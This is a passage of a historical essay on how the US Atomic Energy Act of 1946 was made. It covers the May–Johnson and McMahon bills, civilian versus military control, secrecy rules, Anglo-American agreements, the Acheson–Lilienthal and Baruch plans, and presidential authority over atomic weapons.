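The Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists saw this problem too. They wrote in their petition that neither the commission nor the administrator was responsible "to the President or any other authority" in making or enforcing policy, and that both would be virtually immune from outside criticism because their own security regulations could conceal the actions that deserved it. This charge was more serious than that of military influence, because a President can usually dismiss a general who ignores him but would have found it difficult to dismiss a civilian commissioner under the bill. Voters might also never have learned of actions they would have objected to.

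Harold Smith was the clearest opponent of such arrangements inside the government. As Director of the Bureau of the Budget, he advised Truman on how to organise federal agencies. *Presidential Management and Budgeting from War to Peace* (Lee, 2022) describes his long quarrel with Bush over a planned agency to fund scientific research. Bush wanted a board of scientists to control it, but Smith insisted on a single head whom the President could appoint and remove, with the scientists as advisers. He told a meeting in August 1945 that scientists were not "a special breed with special consciences and special intelligence." Truman agreed with him. In June, when signing letters that kept the National Academy of Sciences, a private body of scientists, from controlling military research, Truman had said, "We cannot let this outfit run the Government."

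Smith applied the same principles to atomic energy when he testified to the Senate early in 1946. He recommended only three commissioners, because a larger board would fill up with representatives of special interests, and said they should serve at the President's pleasure. He also wanted the President to appoint a general manager. He did not think atomic energy was so extraordinary that it should be exempt from ordinary presidential direction. Lee does not quote Smith on the May–Johnson bill, but the bill's nine commissioners with protected tenure were almost the opposite of what Smith recommended.

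Insulating the commissioners from political control had some merit. They could refuse to hand out jobs as political favours, and could plan research that would take longer than one President's term. Congress had already created independent commissions to regulate industries, and at the hearing a senator suggested to Smith that the atomic commission should follow their model. Smith answered that those bodies were independent because they acted somewhat like courts, whereas running the atomic programme was ordinary executive work. The bill's own drafters had already accepted that the commission would not act like a court. On 19 July Royall had told the Interim Committee that the bill gave it no quasi-judicial power, and the members agreed that it should have none.

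Smith's was the most fundamental objection to the bill, because the commission would have made political decisions about how much fissionable material to produce, what research to allow and what the public could read. Bush's plan for government by experts treated these decisions as largely technical and would have given them to people chosen for their eminence, whom voters could not remove even indirectly. Having commissioners serve at the President's pleasure, as Smith proposed, would have made the President answerable for what they did, but the public still could not have judged his choices without knowing about them.

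### Truman withdraws his support

Truman had never committed himself to the bill's details. He did not name any bill in his message of 3 October, although the National WWII Museum describes it as urging support for the May–Johnson bill. He asked for a commission that would "interfere as little as possible" with private research and enterprise, but did not specify nine members, part-time service or places for officers. This made it easier for him to back away when the bill ran into trouble.

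Sources disagree on whether Truman's departments had approved the bill. *The May-Johnson Bill* states that the affected federal agencies had approved the bill before Truman called for its passage. The National WWII Museum states that neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other agency had cleared it. Given Smith's views, it is hard to believe that he examined the bill without objecting.

After the hearings, Snyder's office produced an analysis that gave Truman a reason to reconsider the bill. It criticised the lack of emphasis on research into peaceful uses and recommended drawing on scientific expertise. Snyder was an old friend who had served with Truman in the First World War, according to Time's *Banker Boss*, and had spent most of his career in banking, so he was unlikely to be seen as an ally of radical scientists. The museum concludes that the testimony and public outcry convinced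 Truman that the bill clashed with expert opinion. By the end of 1945 Truman had withdrawn his support.

Truman's later requests suggest that the argument about presidential authority also mattered to him. Smith discussed atomic energy with him on 21 January 1946, and Lee records that Truman approved Smith's approach. Less than two weeks later, Truman sent the Senate committee a letter listing what he now considered essential (Truman Library 1946). He wanted all the commissioners to be full-time civilians, although former officers could serve. He preferred three members because experience had shown larger groups to be "unwieldy." The scientists had demanded a civilian commission, but the preference for three members matches Smith's advice.

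The bill's defeat left the Army in charge for another year. In November 1945, when Groves realised that Congress would not pass a law as soon as he had expected, he asked the project's leading scientists to draw up the first rules for deciding which atomic information to release. The Manhattan Project's declassification office began full operation under those rules in March 1946, while senators were still working on the bill that would replace May–Johnson.

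## How the McMahon bill became law

A special Senate committee, created on 22 October 1945, produced the bill that replaced May–Johnson. Its chairman was Brien McMahon, a first-year Democratic senator from Connecticut. According to *The McMahon Bill*, he secured the committee's creation after Vandenberg's proposal for a joint committee of both houses failed. *Arms Control Today* quotes McMahon calling the bomb "the most important thing in history since the birth of Jesus Christ," and he revered the scientists who had made it. Some of the committee's ten other members were likely to be harder to win over, including Vandenberg, May–Johnson sponsor Edwin Johnson, and retired admiral Thomas Hart.

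### The committee's advisers and its main witness

McMahon found his advisers among the critics of May–Johnson. Edward Condon, one of the scientists who had denounced the one-day House hearing, became the committee's scientific adviser. James Newman, a lawyer from Snyder's office, became its special assistant. That office's analysis had given Truman a reason to reconsider May–Johnson. Newman and Byron Miller, another lawyer from the office, drafted most of the new bill with help from Edward Levi, the law professor whom the Chicago scientists had consulted. Miller later wrote a history of the Act, *A Law Is Passed* (1948).

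Groves testified on 28 November, the second day of hearings. In his opening statement, printed in the Senate committee's *Atomic Energy* hearings (1945), he asked for a commission with broad discretionary powers, independent of every existing agency and subject only to Congress and the President. The Army would help with administration, but the commission would have complete control of policy, so Groves was not asking to keep the programme under the Army. He also urged the senators to treat domestic control separately from international control, which many of the scientists thought were connected, because the country would need domestic control whatever happened internationally.

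The senators could check little of what Groves told them. When they asked about radioactivity in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he said it had caused relatively few casualties and passed on the doctors' opinion that radiation was "a very pleasant way to die." In fact, radiation had killed thousands of people in the two cities, many slowly and painfully. Because Groves still withheld classified facts about the bomb, the committee had to decide who should keep the weapons while knowing very little about them.

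### The bill of 20 December 1945

The committee held hearings daily until 20 December, when McMahon introduced his bill. It created a commission of five full-time civilians, made the government the sole owner of fissionable material, and gave the commission custody of finished weapons.

The bill differed most sharply from May–Johnson on the sharing of information. Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a short history from one of the Tennessee uranium plants, quotes McMahon's original text. Its purposes included a programme for "the free dissemination of basic scientific information," with "maximum liberality" in releasing related technical information. A separate section repeated that basic information could circulate freely. The scientists had asked for this, and *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says the first version represented their views.

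Officials would have found it hard to separate basic information from the rest. Plutonium emits neutrons spontaneously, which is a fact of basic physics but was also the reason the gun design would not work for a plutonium bomb. Even so, a rule favouring release would have required officials to justify keeping such a fact secret. Congress eventually made atomic information secret unless the Commission released it.

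### What Truman asked for

The Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy held a second round of hearings, on the bill itself, from 25 January to 27 February 1946, according to the catalogue entry for its *Atomic energy act of 1946, hearings* (1946). McMahon asked President Truman for his views, and Truman replied on 1 February with five requests in his *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control* (1946). The White House released the letter the next day.

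Truman wanted a small board of full-time civilians and a government monopoly on owning and producing fissionable material, with no private patents in that field. He thought the disadvantages of a monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own material that affected the safety of the whole country. Private firms could patent devices that used atomic energy, but they would have to license them to others at a reasonable royalty so that one company could not keep the benefits to itself.

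Fourth, Truman asked for "genuine freedom to conduct independent research" and for information controls that would not stifle science. Lastly, he wanted the commission to be able to immediately carry out any international agreement on inspection or on producing fissionable material.

In the letter, Truman supported most of what McMahon and the scientists wanted. But he did not say who should have custody of finished weapons, and he proposed no formal way for the armed forces to give their views to a commission that would design and build bombs for them.

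### Groves's objections

Groves opposed the bill even though Truman now supported its main features. According to *The McMahon Bill*, he thought the bill's security provisions were weak and the military's role too small. He also objected to full-time commissioners and to civilian custody of the weapons.

Groves's complaint about the military's role was reasonable, since a commission that never consulted officers might build weapons that did not fit the aircraft or the war plans. That was a reason to require consultation, but it did not show that officers should be commissioners. On custody, he could argue that when a war began, the armed forces would have to wait for another agency to hand over their most powerful weapon, but they already needed the President's order to use it, and he could order the handover at the same time.

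### The Canadian spy case

On 3 February, the day after the White House released Truman's letter, the radio commentator Drew Pearson reported that a Soviet spy ring had operated in Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with papers about the embassy's informants. Canadian police began detaining suspects on 15 February. In March, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic project in Montreal and visited the Chicago laboratory. He admitted giving the Soviets information and small samples of uranium.

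The news broke in the middle of the Senate hearings and made the bill's promises of openness much harder to defend. Y-12 attributes the bill's increasingly conservative drafting in those months to growing suspicion of the Soviet Union. According to Time's *The Congress*, a report on the committee's work that spring, the senators all agreed that the United States should keep the secret, "even though scientists insisted there was no secret to guard." They still had to decide whether civilians or the military should guard it.

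The spy case was a poor argument for military control. Nunn May passed his information in 1945, while the Army ran the American programme under Groves's strict rules, and it took a defector to expose him. The case better supported stronger security provisions, which either civilians or officers could have enforced. It also did not disprove the scientists' view that a capable country would build a bomb without spies.

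### The Vandenberg amendment

By early March the committee had tentatively agreed on a version of McMahon's bill. Vandenberg then proposed a board of military officers. The commission would have to consult the board on every matter the officers considered relevant to the common defence and security, and the officers could appeal to the President if they disagreed with the commission's actions. The committee adopted the amendment over McMahon's opposition.

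Critics called this a military veto. The term was not strictly accurate, because the President would have made the final decision, but the amendment was very broad. Almost anything the commission did, from designing a power reactor to releasing a paper on plutonium, could affect national defence, and the officers themselves would decide what did. Commissioners might have given way rather than face an appeal over every disputed decision.

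McMahon appealed to the public in a national radio broadcast in March 1946, warning of a "militaristic oligarchy," according to Arms Control Today. The scientists' organisations and their allies campaigned against the amendment, and many people wrote to the committee. According to the catalogue of AIP's *U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy records, 1945-1946*, most of the correspondence in the committee's surviving files consists of unsolicited letters from individuals and organisations.

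Vandenberg accepted a narrower version in early April. The board became the Military Liaison Committee, and the Commission had to consult it only on the military applications of atomic energy. The officers would still judge what counted as a military application, but they could no longer claim a say in all security matters. If they objected to a decision, they had to persuade the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, both civilians, to take it to the President.

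Arms Control Today argues that the compromise undermined the idea of an independent commission, and notes that Truman accepted it although he had supported McMahon's original bill. The compromise did give the armed forces a permanent place in the Commission's work. But the right of appeal was less of a concession for Truman, who had never wanted a commission beyond his control. It ensured that serious disputes between civilians and officers would reach an elected official.

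*Time* reported that another dispute over whether the commissioners should be civilians or officers delayed the bill before the committee finished it. The catalogue entry for McMahon's report to the Senate, *Atomic energy act of 1946, report to accompany S. 1717* (1946), gives its date as 19 April.

### The votes in Congress

The Senate passed the bill on 1 June. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Power* reported that both parties had sponsored it and that senators meant it to work smoothly with any system of international control.

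The House was less friendly to the bill, which went to the Military Affairs Committee, still chaired by Andrew Jackson May. In October he had planned a single day of hearings on his own bill. This time the hearings ran from 11 to 26 June, according to the catalogue entry for the committee's *Atomic energy, hearings* (1946). May did not submit his report, *Atomic energy act of 1946, report to accompany S. 1717* (1946), to the House until 10 July.

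Members then voted to put one military representative on the Commission. They also voted 99 to 94 to remove a Senate provision that would have permitted sharing information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations. Representative Elston of Ohio argued that the provision amounted to a promise in advance to give away industrial secrets, according to *Industrial Uses* (1946), a report in New Zealand's Evening Star. The House passed its amended bill on 20 July by 265 votes to 79.

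A conference of members from both houses had to reconcile the two versions. According to *Time*, the senators, led by Vandenberg, refused to accept a military commissioner, and the House backed down. Vandenberg's role suggests that in March he had wanted to give the armed forces a voice rather than control. *The McMahon Bill* records that the conference removed most of the substantive House amendments.

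The final law kept some restrictions on information. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* mentions last-minute changes that imposed heavy punishments for distributing nuclear secrets. The law also barred exchanges of industrial information with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This was stricter than the House version, which had only deleted the Senate's provision.

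The agreed version of the bill dates to 25 July 1946, according to the catalogue entry for *Atomic energy act of 1946, conference report to accompany S. 1717* (May, 1946). Both houses approved it the next day, according to AIP, and Truman signed it on 1 August. A photograph of the signing, reproduced by the National WWII Museum, shows Edwin Johnson standing with McMahon among the senators around the President's desk.

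### What each side gained and gave up

Supporters of civilian control won the argument about who would run the programme. All five commissioners would be full-time civilians, and the Commission would take over the Army's plants and keep the finished weapons unless the President directed otherwise. But the scientists did not get most of what they had sought on sharing information. According to Y-12, the section on free dissemination was gone from the bill by August. The new law allowed a civilian agency to continue much of the secrecy that the scientists had campaigned against.

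The armed forces gave up the plants and failed to get a seat on the Commission. In return, they got a legal right to be consulted and a way to appeal. Groves got tighter security provisions but lost on full-time commissioners and on custody. Truman got a government monopoly and civilian commissioners. However, Congress chose five commissioners instead of the three he had preferred, and largely disregarded what he had written about controls on information.

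*The McMahon Bill* calls the outcome a victory for the supporters of civilian authority, and civilians did take over the programme. But the months between December and August were a defeat for the public's ability to know what the programme was doing. The campaign had concentrated on keeping soldiers out, so its supporters were badly placed to object when civilians were given the job of enforcing secrecy.

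### The agreements Congress had not seen

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* states in its opening section that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined." Congress also passed the law without knowing about the government's wartime agreements with Britain. The government could have disclosed them, but Congress did not learn of them until 1947.

These agreements gave Britain the right to be asked before the United States used the bomb, and they also covered the exchange of information, as Arneson sets out in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later State Department memorandum. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 promised "full and effective interchange" between people in the two countries doing the same research, but left information about large plants to special arrangements. At Hyde Park in 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill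 agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after the defeat of Japan unless both governments ended it. In November 1945 Truman signed a further memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, in favour of "full and effective cooperation."

Attlee took this to include information about building plants, because Britain had decided to produce plutonium itself. The Americans on the Combined Policy Committee were unwilling. They worried that a new agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations and would damage the negotiations there on international control. They also doubted that it was wise to help build plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. The committee reached deadlock on 15 April 1946.

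In *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs, Truman recounts his exchange with Attlee. On 20 April Truman wrote that nobody had told him the November memorandum was meant to oblige the United States to help build another plant, and that he would not have signed it if they had. The three governments had publicly proposed international control the day before he signed, and he did not want people to say that the next morning they had made a secret deal to spread the technology.

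Attlee replied on 7 June, six days after the Senate passed the bill. He argued that British scientists had been among the first to explore the bomb and had joined the American effort believing that they would share in its findings. He also complained that the United States was still willing to cooperate on uranium supplies but wanted to stop pooling information. Truman explains in his memoirs that he could not answer while Congress was still acting, and that any bill it passed would plainly restrict cooperation with Britain.

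Truman had a good case on the Quebec Agreement, which had never promised unrestricted information about plants, but Attlee had the better case on the Hyde Park agreement, which expressly extended collaboration beyond the war. The Canadians stayed out of the argument. Their embassy remarked only that Canada had always given the Americans full information about its own work, in a letter that Acheson (1946) forwarded to the White House in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*. Acheson thought Mackenzie King was avoiding interpreting the agreement at all.

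The breach with Britain came before the Act that is often blamed for it. Truman's officials had refused the information in April, and he had backed them, more than three months before he signed the law. A President could have reversed that refusal, but after the Act only Congress could. In June 1947 the British Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, complained that the United States had not observed the arrangements made at Quebec and Hyde Park. The American ambassador, Douglas, reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* that he had answered that the law bound his government.

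Vandenberg's behaviour in 1947 suggests that Congress would not have made an exception for Britain even if it had known of these promises. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* describes a meeting that November at which he and the Under Secretary of State, Robert Lovett, discussed the agreements with Vandenberg and Senator Bourke Hickenlooper. Lovett proposed to scrap the consent clause and get most of Britain's uranium stockpile moved to Canada. Vandenberg approved, and said he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the negotiators did not achieve this. Knowing about the agreements might therefore have made the senators of 1946 less generous. But they would at least have known that they were legislating against an ally's claims, and could have heard the reasons for honouring them.

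The new arrangement of January 1948 gave the United States nearly everything Lovett wanted. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, Lovett (1948) told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which by then supervised the programme for Congress, that American plants would receive the entire uranium output of the Belgian Congo for two years. Britain would also run down most of a stockpile of about 3,200 tons. In return, the British got information exchanges in nine agreed areas. Arneson later admitted that the United States had been more restrictive than the British would have liked, and called the Act "the inhibiting factor."

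The State Department did not treat the 1948 arrangement as a treaty, so the Senate never voted on it. Lovett hoped to avoid giving each member of the Joint Committee a copy. He nevertheless assured them that it was not one of the "mysterious under-cover arrangements" of the war years, and that this time the government had settled its position with the committee's knowledge.

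## What the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let each body decide

The Atomic Energy Act put five commissioners in charge of the atomic programme, but it gave the President several of the largest military decisions. The table shows who made each decision, whom they had to consult, and who could overrule them. Congress could also check any of these decisions by passing a new law or refusing to provide the money, which the table does not show.

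| Decision | Who makes it | Whom they must consult | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing commissioners and the General Manager | The President | The Senate | The Senate, by refusing consent |
| Removing a commissioner | The President, for specified faults only | Nobody | Nobody named in the Act |
| How much fissionable material to produce | The President, at least once a year | Nobody | Nobody |
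| Whether to make bombs, and how many | The President, at least once a year | Nobody | Nobody |
| How to develop, make and store bombs | The Commission | The Military Liaison Committee | The President, if the Secretary of War or of the Navy appeals |
| Handing weapons to the armed forces | The President | Nobody | Nobody |
| Licensing a new civilian use | The Commission | The President and Congress, through a report | Congress, by passing a law |
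| Releasing restricted data | The Commission | The Military Liaison Committee, if the data concern weapons | The President, on the same kind of appeal |
| Accepting an international agreement that overrides the Act | The President, with the approval of the Senate or of Congress | Nobody else | Nobody |
| Ordering the use of a bomb | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### The commissioners and the General Manager

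Congress set the commissioners' pay at $15,000 a year, with $17,500 for the chairman, and barred them from any other employment. The President chose the chairman and had to describe each nominee's experience and qualifications to the Senate. The first five terms would all end on 1 August 1948. After that, members would serve for five years, with one term ending each August from 1949. On this timetable, a President who took office in January 1949 could not have filled a majority of the seats until August 1951. The earliest change to the Act listed in *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (Udell, 1976) is a law of July 1948 that extended the first commissioners' terms.

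The Act's ban on other employment for commissioners was enough to keep serving officers off the Commission, although the clause on commissioners does not contain the word "civilian." But of the Commission's four divisions, for research, production, engineering and military application, the last had to be directed by a member of the armed forces. Congress set aside several older laws so that he could take the job without losing his military status.

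The President could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." He could not dismiss one for disagreeing with him, although Harold Smith, his budget director, had told the Senate that he should be able to. Congress has often given members of regulatory commissions this protection, and in 1935 the Supreme Court upheld it for the Federal Trade Commission, reasoning that the trade commissioners' work resembled that of a legislature or a court. Running the atomic programme was ordinary executive work, as Smith had argued, so a President could have challenged the clause from the start.

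His case would be stronger now. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled the 1935 decision, six to three, on 29 June 2026. The majority held that the trade commissioners exercise executive power and that the President must therefore be able to remove them at will. The Court left most other agencies to later cases and upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors the same day. The heads of an agency that built bombs would probably lose their protection from removal.

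The General Manager ran the programme from day to day. The Commission decided which of its executive functions to give him. The President appointed him, and the commissioners could only make recommendations about hiring or removing him. Congress set no limit on the President's reasons for dismissing him. The President's power over the post made him more clearly answerable for how the programme ran, as Smith had wanted. It also meant that a General Manager who quarrelled with the commissioners could look to the President for support.

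### The scientists' and officers' committees

The General Advisory Committee advised the Commission on scientific and technical questions about materials, production and research. The President appointed its nine members from civilian life for six-year terms, without needing the Senate's consent. They had to meet at least four times a year and were paid $50 a day. The Commission did not have to consult them before it acted, and they had no formal way to take a disagreement to the President.

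The officers on the Military Liaison Committee had much stronger rights. The Secretaries of War and the Navy chose them and decided how many there would be. The Commission had to consult the Committee on military applications, including the development, manufacture, use and storage of bombs. Each body had to share information with the other. The Committee had to keep the Commission fully informed of the two departments' own atomic work, so the Army could not lawfully run a separate project in secret from the civilians.

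The officers could object to what the Commission did or failed to do, but they could appeal through a Secretary only if they concluded that its conduct was harming their departments' legal responsibilities. The difference between the two committees would matter most in an argument over whether to build a new weapon at all. Officers who wanted the weapon had a legal route to the President, while scientists who thought it unwise could write him a letter. Officials could easily stop such a letter, as Szilard had found in 1945.

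### Making bombs and handing them over

Section 6 of the Act allowed the Commission to do military research and to produce atomic bombs. It could produce bombs only to the extent that the President gave his "express consent and direction," so he could set the number. The punctuation suggests that this condition covered production but not research, which would have let the Commission work on new designs without asking him.

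Section 6 required the President to renew his consent at least once a year, or the Commission's authority to make bombs would lapse. Under the strike order of 25 July 1945, by contrast, attacks would have continued until someone stopped them. A distracted President under the Act would have halted production by accident, which was safer than letting attacks continue by accident, though it could have been dangerous in a crisis.

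Section 4 also required the President to determine, at least once a year, how much fissionable material the Commission would produce. This decision had longer-lasting effects than the one on bombs, because the size of the plutonium stock a President built up limited for years how many weapons his successors could order quickly. Neither clause required the President to consult anyone or give reasons.

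Congress required the President to transfer all existing atomic weapons and their parts to the Commission. Anyone who deliberately made, transferred or acquired such a weapon without the Commission's authority faced up to five years in prison. If the offender meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death. The Act defined a "person" to include any agency of the United States, so the ban applied to both the Army and private companies.

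The President could lift the ban in two ways. He could direct the Commission to supply the armed forces with material or weapons "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense," or to authorise them to make or acquire atomic weapons of their own. He did not have to declare an emergency, set a date for the weapons' return or notify Congress, so civilian possession of the bomb lasted only as long as he wanted it to.

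The President had less freedom over the plants. The Commission alone owned every facility that could produce enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Section 6 gave him no power to change this, and giving the Army its own plutonium reactors would have required a new law.

### New civilian uses

The Act gave Congress notice of civilian uses of atomic energy before they began. When the Commission thought a use had become practical, it had to send the President a report on the facts and the likely social, political, economic and international effects. The President then had to send the report to Congress with his own recommendations. The Commission could not issue a licence until Congress had been in session for 90 days after receiving the report, not counting any adjournment of more than three days.

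After the wait, the Commission could start issuing licences for the new use without Congress's approval. To prevent that, Congress had to pass a law, which the President could veto. Still, the wait gave members time to study the report and respond. According to Udell's list, Congress kept a requirement for a finding that a new use was of "practical value" until December 1970.

The President could double the output of bombs without any such delay. A public debate about weapons would also have informed the Soviet Union, which was a reason to treat them differently. Congress could have avoided that problem by requiring a 90-day report to a few members in private, but it did not ask for one.

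### The Joint Committee's right to know

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy consisted of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from the same party in either group. The Commission was legally required to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities, whereas during the war the Army had chosen to tell seven members of Congress what the Manhattan Project was for because it needed funding. Every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy went to the Joint Committee, which could hire its own experts and compel witnesses to testify or produce documents.

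The Act required the Commission, but not the President, to keep the Joint Committee informed. Committee members could usually expect to hear of the President's orders when the Commission carried them out. They could not veto a decision, but they could question the people who made it and propose a law to reverse it.

The rest of Congress received a report from the Commission each January and July. The Act also let Congress exempt parts of the Commission's spending from ordinary accounting and accept the Commission's own certificate instead. The Interim Committee had wanted much the same exemption for the commission proposed in the May–Johnson bill.

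### Restricted data

Restricted data covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. This information was secret unless the Commission decided that publishing it would not harm national security. No official had to mark a document as secret first. A university physicist who worked out a better way to separate uranium would have created restricted data, even if the government did not know about him.

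The penalties for disclosing restricted data depended on intent. Someone who disclosed it to injure the United States or help a foreign country could go to prison for up to 20 years. If the aim was to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. Someone who only had "reason to believe" that the data would be used in either way faced up to ten years and a $10,000 fine. The longest of these sentences were much longer than those in the May–Johnson bill, which the scientists had attacked as too strict.

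Most scientists and journalists had no wish to help a foreign power, so the lesser offence worried them more. Foreign governments read American newspapers and journals, so a person who published a fact about reactors could expect them to see it, but might not know whether a prosecutor would consider it useful to them. Congress provided some protection by letting only the Attorney General order a prosecution, after advising the Commission. Anyone who wanted access to restricted data through the Commission's contracts had to pass an FBI investigation of their "character, associations, and loyalty."

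Congress told the Commission to encourage the spread of scientific information, because scientists needed a "free interchange of ideas and criticisms." But it set no deadline for reviewing information and gave outsiders no procedure for requesting its release. Officials risked very little by withholding too much, while releasing too much could endanger the country and their own careers. The courts could review the Commission's actions, but outsiders would have found it hard to argue for the release of a document without knowing what was in it.

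These rules weakened the accountability that the rest of the Act provided. The President, who answered to voters, set the number of bombs and the amount of fissionable material. Both figures could fall within restricted data, and no clause required him to publish either, so voters could not know how many bombs he had ordered. The Joint Committee could know, but its members could hardly explain an objection to the public without revealing what they objected to.

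### International control and the Acheson–Lilienthal plan

Section 8 let an international agreement made after the Act override any part of the Act that conflicted with it. The agreement had to be either a treaty that the Senate approved or another kind of agreement that Congress approved. The wartime promises to Britain came too early to qualify, but a later agreement could have let the United States hand its plants to an international body without first repealing the Commission's monopoly.

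The American government had designed an international body to control atomic energy that spring. In January 1946 Secretary of State Byrnes appointed a committee of Bush, Conant, Groves and McCloy, chaired by his Under Secretary, Dean Acheson. The committee appointed five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority and led the group, Oppenheimer, and executives from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explained what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

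The consultants first studied inspection and concluded that it could not work alone. A country producing plutonium for power stations does most of the same things as one producing it for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended. Guarding against theft at a single uranium separation plant might take 300 inspectors. They would need to know as much as the people they were watching, and few able scientists would want to spend a career looking for bad faith. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

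The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out every dangerous activity worldwide, including mining uranium, producing fissionable material, and doing all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers, run small research reactors, and build some power stations under licence. This would make inspection much easier. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a warning sign, and inspectors would not have to establish what its owner intended.

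The plan depended partly on "denaturing," adding a substance to plutonium or uranium-235 that made it unsuitable for bombs but still usable in reactors. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that a country could remove the additive with enough effort, and that better bomb designs might make even the treated material usable. They thought it might take two or three years to turn the fuel from one large power reactor into a few weapons. They also expected the boundary between safe and dangerous work to change, and wanted the Authority to keep revising it.

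The Act applied a similar idea within the United States. The Commission owned the large plants and all the fissionable material, but universities could run equipment too small to make a bomb. McMahon's bill had included a government monopoly since December 1945, so this part of the law did not come from the consultants.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several Presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the international authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, which no country should be able to veto. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones. Baruch also said that national atomic authorities should be subordinate to the international one as far as its work required.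 The House was then holding hearings on the bill to create the American authority.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later that countries should ban atomic weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. He refused to give up the veto. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any willingness to change its position in the next six months. The 12-country United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Department of Energy dates the vote to 31 December, but a newspaper dispatch from the meeting (Kihss, 1946) puts it on the 30th. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

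Baruch's stand on the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy objection, but it probably did not decide the outcome. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Stalin agreed in November 1946 to propose international inspection, but a Soviet scientist had advised the government that its position looked weak without inspection. Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

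Soviet officials also had reason to distrust the offer. Under the American plan, other countries would submit to controls while the United States still had its bombs and could decide when to stop making them. The consultants had required that the United States remain relatively secure if the scheme collapsed. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the plan a device for keeping the American monopoly. That was unfair to the consultants' aims, but the monopoly would have lasted through the plan's early stages.

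The US Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's plants on January 1, 1947, two days after the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on the American plan for international control. Since no international agreement overrode the Act, its rules on secrecy and national ownership stayed in force.

### If the Army wanted more bombs

Suppose that in 1947 the Army asks for more bombs and the Commission refuses because it wants to save plutonium for research. If the President's direction for the year already covers the extra bombs, the Commission has no right to refuse, and a commissioner who persists gives the President grounds to remove him for neglect of duty. If it doesn't, the Commission cannot lawfully make them, even if it agrees with the Army.

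In the second case, the officers take their request to the Military Liaison Committee. Making bombs is a military application, so the Commission must consult the committee and receive its written recommendations. If the Commission still refuses, the committee can refer this failure to act to the Secretaries of War and the Navy. Either Secretary can take the dispute to the President if he agrees with the officers. If neither does, the formal appeal ends.

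The President can reject the request or raise the number of bombs. If there is too little plutonium, he may also have to raise his yearly figure for fissionable material, and the new supply would take time to arrive. He can also direct the Commission to let the Army build the extra bombs, though the Army would still depend on the Commission for the material. The commissioners cannot appeal his decision. The scientists on the General Advisory Committee may have told the Commission that the plutonium would be better used for research, but the Act does not require the President to hear from them.

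The law requires the Commission to tell the Joint Committee about the dispute. The committee's members can summon both sides and recommend that Congress cut the budget, or they can press the President to give the Army what it wants. An elected official would settle the dispute, but voters would probably not hear of it, because the number of bombs and the amount of plutonium are secret.

### Who may order the use of a bomb

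No clause in the Act specifies who may order the use of an atomic weapon. The word "use" appears in the list of subjects on which the Commission must consult the officers, and again in the President's power to deliver weapons "for such use as he deems necessary." *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* rejects reading the second phrase as giving him the decision, because the clause is about who physically holds the weapons. That seems right, since the same phrase covers deliveries of fissionable material, which the armed forces might want for research, and there is no mention of any further order once a weapon has reached them.

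In practice the clause gave the President control over the use of the bombs as long as the Commission held them, because the armed forces had none of their own. Kenneth Royall, who had helped draft the May–Johnson bill, did not think this settled who could authorise an atomic attack. In May 1948, as Secretary of the Army, he asked for a study of the question. As The President and the Bomb quotes him, he thought the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might act "on their own initiative," or the government might reserve the decision to the President. The State Department answered that the question had never officially come before it.

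The National Security Council's September 1948 report *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* (NSC-30) called the use of atomic weapons "a decision of highest policy" and gave that decision to the President. This was executive branch policy, which a later President could change without asking Congress. In November 1950, during the Korean War, the White House announced that "by law" only the President could authorise the use of the bomb, but *The President and the Bomb* points out that no such law existed.

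Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 but left the delivery clause largely as it was. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) still lists the clause among the legal sources of the President's sole authority over nuclear weapons. The clause lets him decide whether the armed forces receive a weapon, but it does not require his order before they fire one they already have.

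## The Commission, its advisers and Congress at work, 1947–1954

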